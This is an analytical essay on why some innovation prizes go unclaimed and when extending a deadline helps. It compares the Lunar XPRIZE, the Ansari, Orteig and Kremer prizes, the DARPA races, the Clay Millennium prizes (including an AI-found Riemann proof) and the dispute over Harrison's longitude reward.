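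Synergy Moon, an international alliance, planned to fly on a rocket built by one of its own member companies, Interorbital Systems. The rocket had never flown, and the team released few details about its funding or lander. A contract with a member of the same team is probably weaker evidence of readiness than the word "verified" suggests.

Privman thought a few more months would have helped, and TeamIndus also said it needed about six. XPRIZE told Physics Today that it had collectively decided the year before not to extend the deadline again. SpaceIL did not launch until February 2019, and then crashed on the Moon, so it would almost certainly have missed the later deadline it wanted too. These teams did run short of time, but much of the shortage came from years of waiting for money.

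### How SpaceShipOne won the Ansari X Prize

Diamandis had launched the earlier contest in May 1996, modelling it on the Orteig Prize. He offered $10 million to the first private team to build a craft that could carry three people to an altitude of 100 kilometres, and fly it there twice within two weeks. Burt Rutan's company Scaled Composites won with SpaceShipOne, a small spaceplane that a larger aircraft carried up and released. The spaceplane reached 102.9 kilometres on 29 September 2004 and 112 kilometres on 4 October.

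SpaceShipOne cost $25 million to develop, according to Xconomy, and Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, paid for it. Even a team certain to win the $10 million prize would have had to find another $15 million. Allen could do so without persuading a bank or a venture capital fund that space tourism would ever make money.

XPRIZE also had difficulty raising money. Private donations covered part of the funding, and the foundation took out a "hole-in-one" insurance policy, like those that golf courses buy for tournaments. The organiser pays a premium, and the insurer pays the prize if somebody wins. When SpaceShipOne won, the insurer paid the $10 million. The funding was guaranteed only until 1 January 2005, less than three months after the win.

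The policy let Diamandis offer a large prize without first raising the whole sum. It also made the deadline hard to extend, since he would presumably have had to buy more cover or find $10 million elsewhere. Google could extend the lunar prize by agreeing to keep its money available for longer.

SpaceShipOne's success is weak evidence that the Ansari prize was well judged and the lunar prize wasn't. Of the 26 Ansari teams, only Rutan's reached space. Two others lost uncrewed test vehicles in crashes that August. The Canadian da Vinci Project announced a flight for 2 October, postponed it because some components had not arrived, and never flew. If Allen hadn't funded Rutan's team, the prize would very likely have expired, and people would now say that $10 million was too little.

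### Cost, capital, launches and customers

The ratio of cost to prize explains less of the difference than one might expect. SpaceShipOne cost 2.5 times the Ansari prize. According to Xconomy, applying the same multiple to Google's $20 million produced an early assumption that the lunar winner would spend at least $50 million. Later estimates of $60–100 million raise the multiple to between three and five, which is worse but not hugely so.

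The dollar gap between cost and prize grew much more than the ratio did. Allen had to cover $15 million, and a lunar winner would have had to cover $40–80 million. Even if the lunar mission had cost $50 million, as originally guessed, the ratio would have been the same as in the Ansari prize, but the gap would have been twice as large. A sponsor who doubles the prize and chooses a goal that costs twice as much makes the contest harder to finance, because the winner has to cover twice as much money.

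A bigger purse won't necessarily fix this either. Robert Bigelow, a hotel entrepreneur who planned to put inflatable habitats in orbit, offered $50 million for a craft that could carry crews to them. His America's Space Prize had five times the Ansari purse and a far harder goal. A team had to fly five people to an altitude of at least 400 kilometres, complete two orbits, show that the craft could dock with a habitat, and do it all again within 60 days. It could not discard more than a fifth of the craft or accept government development money. This last rule excluded SpaceX, one of the few companies that might have succeeded. About 40 companies expressed interest, but the others apparently lacked the money. Bigelow said in 2006 that a winner was highly unlikely, as The Space Review noted at the time of Google's announcement. He left the rules unchanged, and the prize expired on 10 January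 2010 without a test flight. Nobody knows what $500 million would have done, but the case shows that the size of a purse has to be judged against what the rules require.

Access to capital clearly mattered. The financial crisis began soon after Google's announcement, and most lunar teams had no wealthy backer like Paul Allen. One of them, Team FREDNET, hoped to raise $40 million by persuading a million people to give $40 each. Privman later said that SpaceIL's own crowdfunding attempts had shown that a team could raise perhaps half a million dollars at most this way.

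But a rich backer wasn't the whole difference. SpaceIL had the support of two large family foundations and raised $55 million, more than twice what SpaceShipOne cost, without completing its mission. Moon Express had a billionaire co-founder, Naveen Jain, but he didn't cover all its costs himself. In December 2017 Hakuto's parent company, ispace, announced that it had raised $90 million, more than any mission in the contest was expected to need, except perhaps the most expensive. That money came too late for the prize and was meant for a new lander and two later flights. By the end of the contest, people were willing to invest in going to the Moon, but for reasons other than winning $20 million.

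Launch prices badly hurt at least one team. The Hindu estimated that TeamIndus's rocket would cost 150–200 crore rupees before insurance, out of a total budget of about 400 crore. The team had raised roughly half the total, so with a free launch it would have had most or all of the money it needed for everything else. This makes Gonzales-Mowrer's admission that XPRIZE expected cheaper launches quite serious. A sponsor could have spent part of the purse on rockets, but it would then have had to choose which teams deserved them.

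Launch schedules were a problem as well as launch prices. Rutan's team built its own carrier aircraft and could fly when it was ready. Most of the lunar finalists had booked space on another company's rocket, often as a secondary payload, and so depended on that company's schedule. Moon Express found a cheap rocket but had to wait until it worked. A cheaper launch would not have helped SpaceIL finish its tests.

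Lack of customers is the best explanation for why the dollar gap lasted so long. *The Space Review* made this point in 2007. The Ansari prize had an obvious market, because many people would like to go to space, and a vehicle that met the criterion was close to one that could carry paying passengers. A rover that could drive 500 metres and send back video was a long way from mining the Moon or building solar power stations from its soil. NASA was the most plausible buyer, but in 2010 it cancelled its programme to return people to the Moon, which made it less likely to become a major customer. It did offer $30 million in total for data from the teams' landers.

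The comparison with space tourism has limits. Tourist flights were still a hope in 2004, and The Space Review cautioned that the idea might not work. Allen didn't need to be sure of it, because he could afford to lose $15 million. When the gap between purse and cost is several times larger, potential backers start asking who the customers are. TeamIndus, which its founders had created mainly for the contest, may have had nothing to sell, and SpaceIL had no plans to sell anything.

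Customers can also make a prize matter less to a team, and the teams best able to pay for a mission cared least about Google's deadline. Moon Express had buyers for its first flight, including the owners of a telescope and a company that sends cremated remains into space. It planned to make their deliveries first and only then try to travel the 500 metres the prize required. The company wrote on its website that it would attempt to win the prize "if available". Bob Richards, its chief executive, called the contest a "sweetener" in an article for SpaceNews.

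SpaceIL's choice in December 2017 shows how weak an incentive the $20 million prize had become. Suppose its donors valued a successful landing at the $85 million it cost. Success would have been worth $105 million, including the prize, if SpaceIL launched untested by March, and $85 million if it launched later. Rushing made sense only if the untested lander was at least four-fifths as likely to succeed as a tested one, and hardly any engineer would believe that. Privman said he would rather do "a proper mission" than meet the deadline.

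## Deadlines and renewals from the Orteig Prize to today

Charles Lindbergh won the Orteig Prize less than two years after its renewal, and it is the favourite example for a common defence of unclaimed prizes, that the sponsor gave up too soon. But the Orteig Prize needed more time for a particular reason, and other prizes paid out late for other reasons, so its success doesn't establish that sponsors of expired prizes mainly need patience.

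### The offer that nobody took up

Raymond Orteig emigrated from France in 1882 and worked his way up from waiter to owner of two New York hotels. He met many French pilots during and after the First World War, and on 22 May 1919 he wrote to the Aero Club of America, offering $25,000 to the first aviator from an Allied country to fly nonstop between New York and Paris, in either direction (letter reprinted in Brady, 2002, *The Orteig Prize*). The offer was good for five years.

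Within weeks, John Alcock and Arthur Whitten Brown flew nonstop from Newfoundland to Ireland, about 1,900 miles. Orteig's route from New York to Paris was 3,600 miles, and nobody entered. HeroX, a company that hosts prize competitions, suggests that the longer flight became technically feasible, though very risky, in the early 1920s, but that may be too early. In May 1923 two US Army pilots flew nonstop across the United States, about 2,500 miles. Their flight was still 1,100 miles shorter than Orteig's route, and they had land beneath them if the engine failed.

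Somebody deciding in 1924 whether to renew the prize could have made a rough forecast from these two flights. If the longest nonstop aeroplane flight grows by a fraction *g* each year, the wait in years is:

*t* = ln(goal ÷ current best) ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

The distance flown grew from 1,900 miles to 2,500 in four years, or about 7% a year. At that rate, someone should have flown 3,600 miles in about 1928, a little over five years after 1923. Two flights are too few to establish a trend, but a five-year renewal would have been a reasonable bet.

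### What changed by 1927

Orteig renewed the offer in June 1925. This time he deposited $25,000 in securities at a bank and put seven trustees in control of them. He dropped the requirement that the pilot come from an Allied country. He also specified a heavier-than-air craft, presumably because a British airship had already flown from Scotland to New York.

Neither rule change explains why people entered the second time. All the leading contenders were French or American, so they could probably have competed under the original terms. The comparison is unusually clean because the sponsor offered the same sum for the same flight both times, but received no attempts under the first offer and several under the second.

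The main difference was the engines. Four of the six main teams that Brady lists used the Wright Whirlwind, a 220-horsepower air-cooled engine. It needed no radiator or water, which saved weight and removed several things that could fail during a day and a half of continuous running. Orteig played no part in its development, which the US Navy had supported because it wanted light engines for carrier aircraft.

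Aircraft had improved as well. Giuseppe Bellanca designed a monoplane for the Wright company to show off the new engine, and in April 1927 Clarence Chamberlin and Bert Acosta circled New York in it for more than 51 hours. They covered about 4,100 miles, farther than the distance to Paris. By then a flight to Paris was clearly possible, at least for an aircraft that could take off safely with enough fuel.

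### Six deaths in eight months

| Date | Crew | Engines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September 1926 | René Fonck and three others | Three Gnome-Rhône Jupiters | Crashed on take-off; two died |
| 16 April 1927 | Richard Byrd and others | Three Whirlwinds | Crashed on landing after a test; three injured |
| 24 April 1927 | Clarence Chamberlin and others | One Whirlwind | Minor damage to landing gear |
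| 26 April 1927 | Noel Davis and Stanton Wooster | Three Whirlwinds | Crashed on a test flight; both died |
| 8 May 1927 | Charles Nungesser and François Coli | One Lorraine-Dietrich | Disappeared after leaving Paris |
| 20 May 1927 | Charles Lindbergh | One Whirlwind | Reached Paris in 33½ hours |

Taking off with enough fuel was the hard part. Fonck's Sikorsky weighed more than 28,000 pounds at take-off, at least 8,000 more than in any test. Its cabin had Spanish leather, mahogany tables and a divan that turned into a bed. The designer, Igor Sikorsky, wanted more tests, but he was broke, and the sponsors were anxious to go before the good weather ended. During take-off, a wheel tore loose and broke part of the rudder. The plane ran off the end of the runway and burned, killing the radio operator and the mechanic.

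Davis knew about the Sikorsky crash and tested his own plane with gradually heavier loads. The plane was 1,130 pounds heavier than he had wanted. For the last test he went from 5,000 pounds of fuel to 9,000, perhaps too large a step, and the plane couldn't climb over a line of trees. Nungesser never tested with full tanks because he thought such a take-off so dangerous that he preferred to do it only once.

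Orteig's renewed offer had years left to run, but these crews hurried because of the season, their backers and one another. In a first-to-finish prize, each team's effective deadline is the day a rival wins, and the sponsor can't postpone it. Byrd, by comparison, hadn't registered for the prize, and his backer, the department store heir Rodman Wanamaker, insisted on more tests. Byrd flew to France at the end of June, couldn't land at Paris because of fog, and ditched off the coast without any deaths.

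### What Lindbergh spent, and the rule he broke

Fonck's Sikorsky and Byrd's Fokker cost about $100,000 each, and the Bellanca about $25,000. Lindbergh's aircraft cost about $10,000, and his backers in St Louis put up roughly $15,000 in all. So the winner spent less than the prize, unlike SpaceShipOne's backer or any plausible winner of the lunar prize.

Counting only the prize money, spending $15,000 to try for $25,000 makes sense only for a team with at least a 60% chance of winning. Lindbergh's chance was surely lower. A $100,000 attempt made no sense even for a team certain to win, because the prize would have covered only a quarter of the cost. Other rewards had to make up the difference. Charles Levine, who owned the Bellanca, wanted publicity to help him win an airmail contract. He also drew up an agreement with his pilots that let him keep about $75,000 of other income from the flight,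 three times the prize.

Lindbergh saved money and weight by flying alone, with one engine and no radio. He also trimmed the unneeded paper from his maps. Relying on one engine was a gamble, since its failure would have ended the flight. He gave much of the credit to his St Louis partners, who looked after the finances and left the technical decisions to him. Levine's team had a ready aircraft and the best test record, but spent May arguing. One of its pilots got a court order to stop the plane leaving without him, and Lindbergh was over Nova Scotia by the time a judge dismissed it.

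Strictly speaking, Lindbergh did not qualify for the Orteig Prize, because the rules required sixty days' notice of an attempt and he had not had time to give it. The trustees waived the requirement at Orteig's request, and Lindbergh received the award on 16 June 1927.

The waiver was sensible. Chamberlin's team had missed the same filing deadline and Byrd hadn't registered, so no rival could claim that the prize was rightfully theirs. Without the waiver, the prize would have stayed unclaimed after Lindbergh had flown from New York to Paris. That would have been a false rejection, where the rules or the judges turn down a real solution. But the waiver depended on Orteig's goodwill. A sponsor who was short of money or disliked the winner could have cited the rules and kept the $25,000.

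### Kremer's prize for human-powered flight

In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for a human-powered aircraft that could fly a figure of eight around two markers half a mile apart. It had to be at least ten feet up at the start and finish. Students at Southampton University got a machine off the ground in 1961, and in 1962 another British aircraft, the Puffin, flew more than half a mile in a nearly straight line, but turning was much harder. Kremer raised the prize to £10,000 in 1967 and £50,000 in 1973, and opened the contest to all nationalities, having originally excluded Americans. On 23 August 1977 the cyclist Bryan Allen pedalled the Gossamer Condor around the course in about seven and a half minutes.

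Unlike the Orteig Prize, the Kremer prize for human-powered flight did not go unclaimed merely because it was offered too early. The pilot supplied the power, and people had not become noticeably stronger between 1959, when the prize was offered, and 1977, when the Condor won it. Paul MacCready, the American engineer who designed the Condor, built it mostly from aluminium tubing, wire and plastic film, which had been available for years. His big advantage was that the plane was crude, so his team could usually repair it within a day of a crash, change something and fly again. The British teams had built delicate wooden machines that could take months to repair.

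The size of the purse also mattered, as it had not for the Orteig Prize. MacCready had guaranteed a relative's loan, which left him about $100,000 in debt, and the prize interested him because £50,000 was worth nearly that much. He started in 1976 and won about a year later. Part of the increase in the purse was inflation. British prices had more than tripled since 1959, so the final sum was worth between two and three times the original in real terms.

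The extra years of the Kremer prize were useful because they kept the offer open until the right person had a reason to try. No sponsor could have forecast this the way one could forecast the range of aeroplanes.

### DARPA's second race

DARPA, the American military's research agency, held its first Grand Challenge on 13 March 2004. It offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest to complete a course of about 140 miles across the Mojave Desert, with a time limit of ten hours. Carnegie Mellon University's vehicle, Sandstorm, went furthest, covering a little over seven miles before it got stuck.

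DARPA promised to hold another race and doubled the prize. On 8 October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's Stanley finished in just under seven hours and won the $2 million. Sandstorm, which had got stuck nineteen months earlier, came second, about eleven minutes behind. All but one of the 23 finalists went further than any vehicle had in 2004.

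The jump from seven miles to 132 in nineteen months came mostly from teams learning what had gone wrong. Sensors and computers had improved somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain it. Many teams had prepared for the first race in about a year and had driven little in real desert, so that race was in effect their first proper test. Stanford, which hadn't competed in 2004, could also study the failures of those who had. The extra million dollars may have attracted a few more teams, but Sandstorm's builders probably didn't need it.

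The best vehicle had covered only 5% of the course, but that distance was a poor guide to how many years away a solution was, because a single mistake ended a run. A vehicle that fails every seven miles may have only a few faults, and fixing them can add a hundred miles.

### The antibiotics prize

The Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance took its name from the reward of 1714 and marked its 300th anniversary, but otherwise borrowed little from it. Its organisers launched it in 2014, when a public vote chose antibiotics from six challenges. The winner would receive £8 million of the £10 million fund. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics before they know whether a patient has a bacterial infection, which helps resistant bacteria spread. The prize was for a quick, cheap and accurate test that would let them check first.

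Teams originally had about five years. The organisers extended the contest, and in June 2024 they gave the £8 million to Sysmex Astrego, a Swedish company. Its test for urinary tract infections can detect bacteria in a urine sample within 15 minutes and identify a suitable antibiotic within 45.

The case for waiting is strong here. Researchers at Uppsala University published the method behind the test in 2017. It traps single bacteria in tiny channels on a chip, exposes them to antibiotics and uses a microscope to see whether they keep growing. A team starting from that paper would have had only about two years before the first deadline to turn it into a reliable product, which isn't much time for a medical device. Cheap chips and automated imaging were also improving independently of the prize.

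It is less clear how much the prize sped up the test's development. Any company with a working test would hope to sell it to hospitals and clinics worldwide anyway, and the winner's owner, Sysmex, is a large Japanese diagnostics group. The winning test also covers only one type of infection, so the organisers had waited for a good solution to part of the problem.

### Prizes with no deadline

A sponsor can also offer a prize with no deadline, so that it never expires. The Clay Mathematics Institute did this on 24 May 2000, when it offered $1 million for each of seven famous problems. The institute was only a year old at the time, according to *Clay Mathematics Institute $1,000,000 Prize problems* (Shipman, 2000). Prize money can go unclaimed even after someone solves the problem. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture but turned down the prize when Clay offered it to him in 2010.

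The best known of the seven was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The prize stood for 26 years, but mathematicians were not necessarily pursuing the money for all that time. Arthur Jaffe, who helped to set up the prizes, told Harvard Magazine that the money was secondary, because whoever solved one of the problems would "become immortal". The title of Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* suggests that few people were working on the hypothesis directly by 2026. The prize was also fixed at $1 million, which now buys roughly half of what it did in 2000.

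Then the problem was solved very quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had been asked to resolve the hypothesis and had failed, but had found a new result on a related question. In *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, Howlett told readers not to confuse that result with a solution. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that an unreleased version of Claude had found a proof of the hypothesis and that a computer had checked it.

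The length of the wait had been almost no help in predicting this. By one crude rule, something that has lasted *T* years has a chance of about *t* ÷ (*T* + *t*) of ending in the next *t* years. Applied in August 2026 to a prize that had stood for 26 years, the rule gives about a 1% chance of a proof within three months. Counting from 1859 lowers that to less than 0.2%. The rule assumes that the future will resemble the past, but mathematicians had only just acquired AI systems that could do this kind of work.

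### Will Clay pay for the proof?

Clay has not decided. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that conversations were continuing, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) contains the current rules, which date from September 2018. Clay doesn't accept direct submissions. A solution must first appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, then survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance among mathematicians. If Clay thinks it merits detailed consideration, a committee of at least three people examines it. Because of the two-year wait, Clay couldn't have paid before 20 November 2028 even if a journal had published the proof on the day Alpöge announced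 it.

The proof will be awkward to referee because it runs to 17 million lines of code, or about 250,000 pages, and no referee will read it all. But the rules let Clay relax its publication requirements if experts advise that a solution is probably correct, and a computer check is an excellent reason to think it is.

Acceptance is a more interesting problem. When Clay wrote its rules, a correct proof usually came with an explanation that mathematicians could follow, but now they have a correct proof without much of an explanation. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) welcomed the result but said that the path to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. It added that the principles behind the rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

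The 2018 rules don't list human understanding as a condition. They say Clay may consider publications, conferences and awards that discuss a solution, and anything else that indicates consensus. Because a computer has checked the proof, mathematicians could agree that the hypothesis is true long before they understand why. If Clay also insists on understanding, it will be reading a condition into the rules that an entrant could reasonably have missed. But understanding is much of what Clay wanted from the prizes, and mathematicians have started working towards it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof.

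Clay also has to decide whom to pay. Under its rules, "any person" without certain ties to the institute may be eligible, which seems to exclude Claude but not Alpöge. The institute can also share a prize with people whose earlier work provided insights crucial to the solution. In September 2026, a solution was announced to another of the seven problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on the motion of fluids. A commenter on the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), then imagined a similar outcome, in which the money might go to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose research programme had led to the solution, because Clay couldn't give it to an AI.

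Finally, Clay may pay nobody if it can't settle who deserves the credit or whether an award is appropriate. It would then reconsider only after another two years, and only if new information came to light. The Riemann prize could therefore go unpaid even after the problem was solved, and the lack of payment would not be evidence of how hard the problem was.

### When more time helps

Extending a deadline is most likely to produce a winner when the technology the prize depends on is already improving for other reasons. A sponsor can check this at the deadline by comparing the best performance so far with the best at launch. If the gap to the goal has closed by half, renewal is likely to work. If it has hardly changed, the sponsor is waiting for someone like MacCready, and might do better to change the purse or the entry rules to attract such a person.

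The faster a field is improving on its own, the less a prize contributes. Two weeks after Lindbergh's flight, Chamberlin and Levine flew the Bellanca across the Atlantic and almost to Berlin, and Byrd crossed before the end of June. Without Lindbergh, somebody would very probably have reached Paris that summer. The prize had encouraged some of these rivals, so it may deserve more credit than those few weeks suggest, but better engines would have brought the flight within reach anyway. XPRIZE's genomics competition was an extreme case, where progress made the goal achievable and the prize pointless at the same time. A sponsor is more likely to get a winner in a fast-moving field, but one who wants the prize to make a difference may have to choose a slower field and accept a greater risk of never paying out.

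More time alone does little about obstacles that aren't technical. Most teams in XPRIZE's lunar competition lacked customers and capital, and extending the deadline could not fix that. An extension also delays what teams can learn from failing. DARPA's teams learned so much in 2004 partly because the agency held the race on schedule, let every team fail in public, and only then offered more money. If it had postponed the race until the vehicles were ready, the teams might have spent the extra year on the wrong problems.

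One reason to renew a prize after its deadline, rather than extend it beforehand, is that the sponsor can change a bad rule, as Orteig did, without upsetting teams that have already built something to fit the old one. The sponsor also has a natural point at which to end the prize. But teams with half-finished work may run out of money while they wait to hear whether the prize will be renewed. DARPA reduced this risk by promising almost immediately to hold a second race. Orteig left a gap of about a year, which did little harm because nobody had started work.

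These examples don't show that most unclaimed prizes were early. The Orteig, Kremer and DARPA prizes are famous because somebody eventually won them, and few people write histories of renewed prizes that failed again. A fairer test would take a list of expired prizes and count how many of their goals somebody reached within five or ten years of the deadline.

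## The Longitude rewards and the dispute over who had won

The Commissioners of Longitude, who judged Parliament's longitude rewards, received a solution and doubted whether it was the kind they wanted, as the Clay Mathematics Institute later did. In 1764 a watch by John Harrison, a self-taught English clockmaker, kept time on a voyage to Barbados about three times as accurately as the largest reward required. The Commissioners agreed that it had, but doubted that anyone else could make such a watch. On their advice, Parliament withheld half the money until someone else made one, and Harrison thought he had been cheated.

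### Finding longitude from the time

Sailors could work out their latitude, or position north or south, from the height of the noon sun. Longitude, the position east or west, is harder because the Earth's rotation carries every place at a given latitude past the same sun and stars. But the rotation is regular. The Earth turns 360° in 24 hours, or 15° an hour, so noon comes four minutes later for every degree that a ship sails west. A navigator who knows both the local time and the time at some reference port can therefore calculate the longitude between them:

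*difference in longitude (degrees)* = 15 × *difference in time (hours)*

If it is noon on the ship and 3 p.m. in Portsmouth, the ship is 45° west of Portsmouth.

Harrison explained in his 1767 polemic, *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*, that a sailor could find local time by observing the sun for a few minutes in the morning or afternoon. Knowing the time back in port was much harder. Isaac Newton told Parliament that a good enough watch "hath never been made", in testimony that the website Adam Smith, Esq. (2013) quotes. He blamed the ship's motion, changes in temperature and damp, and the variation of gravity with latitude.

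### What Parliament offered in 1714

Parliament passed the first Longitude Act in July 1714, after a public campaign by William Whiston and Humphry Ditton. Baker (2014), in *Finding latitude in longitude*, suspects that these two men also started the mistaken story that ignorance of longitude caused a naval disaster off the Isles of Scilly in 1707. The size of the reward depended on the accuracy of the method, as the extract from the Act published by Royal Museums Greenwich sets out. The Act gives the limits as distances, but each is equivalent to a clock error:

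| Reward | Largest error allowed | In degrees | In clock time | Per day over six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 60 geographical miles | 1° | 240 seconds | 5.7 seconds |
| £15,000 | 40 geographical miles | ⅔° | 160 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| £20,000 | 30 geographical miles | ½° | 120 seconds | 2.9 seconds |

The daily figures assume that a voyage to the West Indies takes 42 days and that the clock always errs in the same direction. They apply only to errors the navigator can't predict. A watch that gains exactly ten seconds every day is as useful as a perfect one, because the navigator can subtract the gain. Clockmakers call this regular gain or loss the watch's rate, and Harrison and his judges later quarrelled about it.

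The Commissioners were to pay half of a reward once most of them agreed that the method protected ships within 80 miles of the shore, where the danger was greatest. They were to pay the other half once a ship had used the method to reach the West Indies without exceeding the permitted error. But the Act also required the method to be "practicable and useful at sea" (quoted in Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude*). Parliament did not specify whether a successful voyage was enough to prove this, and Baker calls the wording "potentially conflicting".

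The Commissioners could also spend up to £2,000 on trials and give smaller rewards to useful methods that missed all three limits. There were 24 Commissioners, some named individually and others appointed because of the offices they held. Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Launching the Eighteenth-Century Search for Longitude* that Parliament never intended them to form a standing committee. Their first known meeting was in 1737. Until then, inventors mostly wrote to the Astronomer Royal, the Royal Society or the Admiralty, as they had before the Act. Their ideas, including eclipses, signals and the variation of the compass, were also mostly old, but it takes statistical work to tell whether the rewards increased the amount of longitude research.

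### A watch or the Moon

Harrison was a carpenter who had built wooden longcase clocks accurate to about a second a month. His first sea clock, now known as H1, had two linked balances instead of a pendulum. They swung in opposite directions, so a lurch of the ship that sped up one slowed the other. Harrison took H1 to Lisbon and back in 1736. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, the clock ran badly at first but much better on the way home, when Harrison correctly told the ship's officers that they were 60 miles off course. History Today's *Longitude* adds that the clock had reached Lisbon with an error far beyond what the reward allowed, and that nobody reported this at the time.

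Harrison built two more large clocks. H2 had a fundamental flaw and never went to trial, and H3 took him 19 years without becoming as accurate as he wanted. In the early 1750s he commissioned a watch with a new kind of balance from another maker, John Jefferys. It ran so well that he used the idea in his fourth timekeeper, H4, which solved the problem. H4 was much smaller than the earlier clocks and looked like an oversized pocket watch. Its large balance beat five times a second and swung widely, so the ship's motion disturbed it less.

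The rival method used the Moon as a clock. The Moon circles the sky in about 27.3 days, so it moves past the stars at about 0.55° an hour. If astronomers can predict the angle between the Moon and a star for every hour at Greenwich, a navigator can measure that angle at sea, look up the Greenwich time at which it occurs, and compare this with the local time. He must also measure how high the Moon and the star are above the horizon, to correct for the atmosphere and for his own position on the Earth.

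The navigator must measure the angle very precisely because the Moon moves so slowly. An error of one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, makes his Greenwich time wrong by about 1.8 minutes and his longitude wrong by nearly half a degree, which is almost the whole error allowed for the £20,000 reward.

Tobias Mayer, a Hanoverian mathematician, produced the first tables of the Moon's motion that were good enough to try, drawing on Leonhard Euler's theoretical work. The London instrument maker John Bird made a measuring circle to Mayer's design, and refining it at sea led to the first marine sextant. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *How did astronomers including Nevil Maskelyne, fifth Astronomer Royal*, James Bradley, an earlier Astronomer Royal, concluded that the tables and a good instrument could fix longitude to within 1°. That would have met the limit for the £10,000 reward.

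Harrison thought that lunar distances were "only true in Theory". For about six days a month, the Moon is too close to the sun to observe. For another 13, he argued, the navigator has to use stars and find a clear horizon in the dark. He doubted that two good observers would agree to within an arcminute even on the remaining 11 days. He was not a neutral critic, but the method was certainly difficult to learn. In 1763 the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne had published a manual, *The British mariner's guide*, whose full title included the words "complete and easy instructions". Four years later a ship's purser, also called John Harrison, used Maskelyne's method to establish the position of Tahiti. The ship's captain wrote in his journal that it was a method "which we did not understand" (Royal Museums Greenwich, 2013).

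### Early grants and two voyages

Eight Commissioners met in June 1737 to discuss Harrison's clock H1. They agreed to give him £500, half of it immediately, to build a better clock, and they kept paying him while he worked on the next ones. The Oikofuge's *Two books about longitude* puts these interim awards at £3,250 over 24 years. They were effectively research grants, since nobody knew whether the work would succeed. Harrison could hardly have spent so long on it without them, so grants deserve some of the credit when longitude is cited as a triumph for prizes.

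Harrison's son William took H4 to Jamaica in 1761. The watch was only five seconds slow on arrival, after correction for a rate of two and two-thirds seconds a day, according to the Captain Cook Society's *Solving the problem of longitude*. The top reward allowed an error of up to 120 seconds.

The Commissioners did not accept the result. To measure a watch's error, a judge has to know the true difference in longitude between the two ends of the voyage, which requires good astronomical observations at both. Two Commissioners distrusted those made at Portsmouth because somebody had moved the instrument between morning and afternoon. Harrison replied that this objection showed they did not understand a very simple device. He also complained that the Commissioners had refused to let him appoint someone to check the calculations, and that he could not see the calculations for three years. When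 he did, he thought two of the three calculations proved nothing and the third was in his favour.

The Commissioners granted John Harrison £2,500 on account, paid in 1762 and 1764, and asked for another voyage. Under a 1763 Act described by the bookseller Book Addiction, Parliament also offered him £5,000 and four years' protection if he fully disclosed how the watch worked. He didn't take the offer, but it suggests that the judges were already worried about disclosure before the second voyage.

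The voyage to Barbados tested the watch against lunar distances and a method using Jupiter's moons. Maskelyne sailed ahead in 1763 to establish the island's longitude, and William Harrison followed with H4 in 1764. *Longitude found* gives the watch's error as 39.2 seconds, or just under ten miles, though other accounts give slightly smaller figures. According to the Linda Hall Library, the lunar method came within about 30 miles, barely meeting the same limit.

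Maskelyne's own figure for the longitude of Barbados was about 8.8 miles out, according to *Second Trial of John Harrison’s H.4 to the West Indies*. The benchmark was therefore nearly as inaccurate as the watch seemed to be. Even if the two errors added together, the watch was less than 19 miles out, well within the 30-mile limit.

The Barbados result alone does not rule out luck. If H4 would have met the limit on only half its voyages, and its errors followed a bell curve, it would still have come within 39 seconds on about 17% of voyages. If we also trust the five-second figure from Jamaica, the chance of such a watch doing so well both times is about one in 250. That is strong evidence that H4 was more reliable than that, but it relies on the trial that the Commissioners had rejected.

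Maskelyne raised a subtler objection, that the watch had errors that happened to cancel out. A watch that ran slow in the cold and fast in the tropics could show the right time on arrival but have misled the crew halfway across. The voyage test could not rule this out, because it depended only on the error at the end.

### New conditions in 1765

In February 1765 the Commissioners agreed that H4 had kept time within the strictest limit of the 1714 Act, and they recommended a new way of splitting the reward. Harrison would receive the first £10,000, less the £2,500 he had already had, for explaining the watch and handing over his timekeepers. He would receive the second £10,000 only once other timekeepers could also find longitude to within half a degree, as Royal Museums Greenwich's *Proposal by the Board of Longitude to pay John Harrison* records.

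Parliament passed this law in May under the title *An Act for explaining and rendering more effectual two Acts*, as if it were only clarifying the earlier Acts. The Act also rewarded the lunar method. Mayer had died in 1762, so his £3,000 went to his widow, Mary, who had to write and ask for its transfer. Euler received £300.

Harrison spent part of that August taking H4 apart in front of Maskelyne and six appointed experts, and explaining it under oath. He received £7,500 in the autumn. He had expected the experts to keep the design secret so that he could also claim rewards from foreign governments. By Harrison's account, one of the experts described the design in the newspapers within a month.

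The terms for the second half were vague. The new Act did not state how many watches Harrison had to make or how the Commissioners would test them. He claimed that they took seven months to choose a number and another eleven to propose a test. They suggested ten months at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich followed by two months on a ship anchored off Kent, but did not promise to pay him if the watches passed.

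They also sent H4 to Greenwich, where Maskelyne tested it for ten months from May 1766. He had become Astronomer Royal, and therefore a Commissioner, in 1765. He concluded that the watch could not be relied on to keep longitude within even one degree on a six-week voyage, though he called it "a useful and valuable Invention".

Much of the argument about this test concerns the watch's rate. H4 was now gaining nearly 20 seconds a day. Over six weeks this adds up to an error of about 14 minutes, or three and a half degrees of longitude, unless the navigator knows the rate and corrects for it. Harrison said he had altered the rate during an experiment and that nobody at the handover had asked him what it was. He accused Maskelyne of judging the first six weeks as though the watch should have had no rate.

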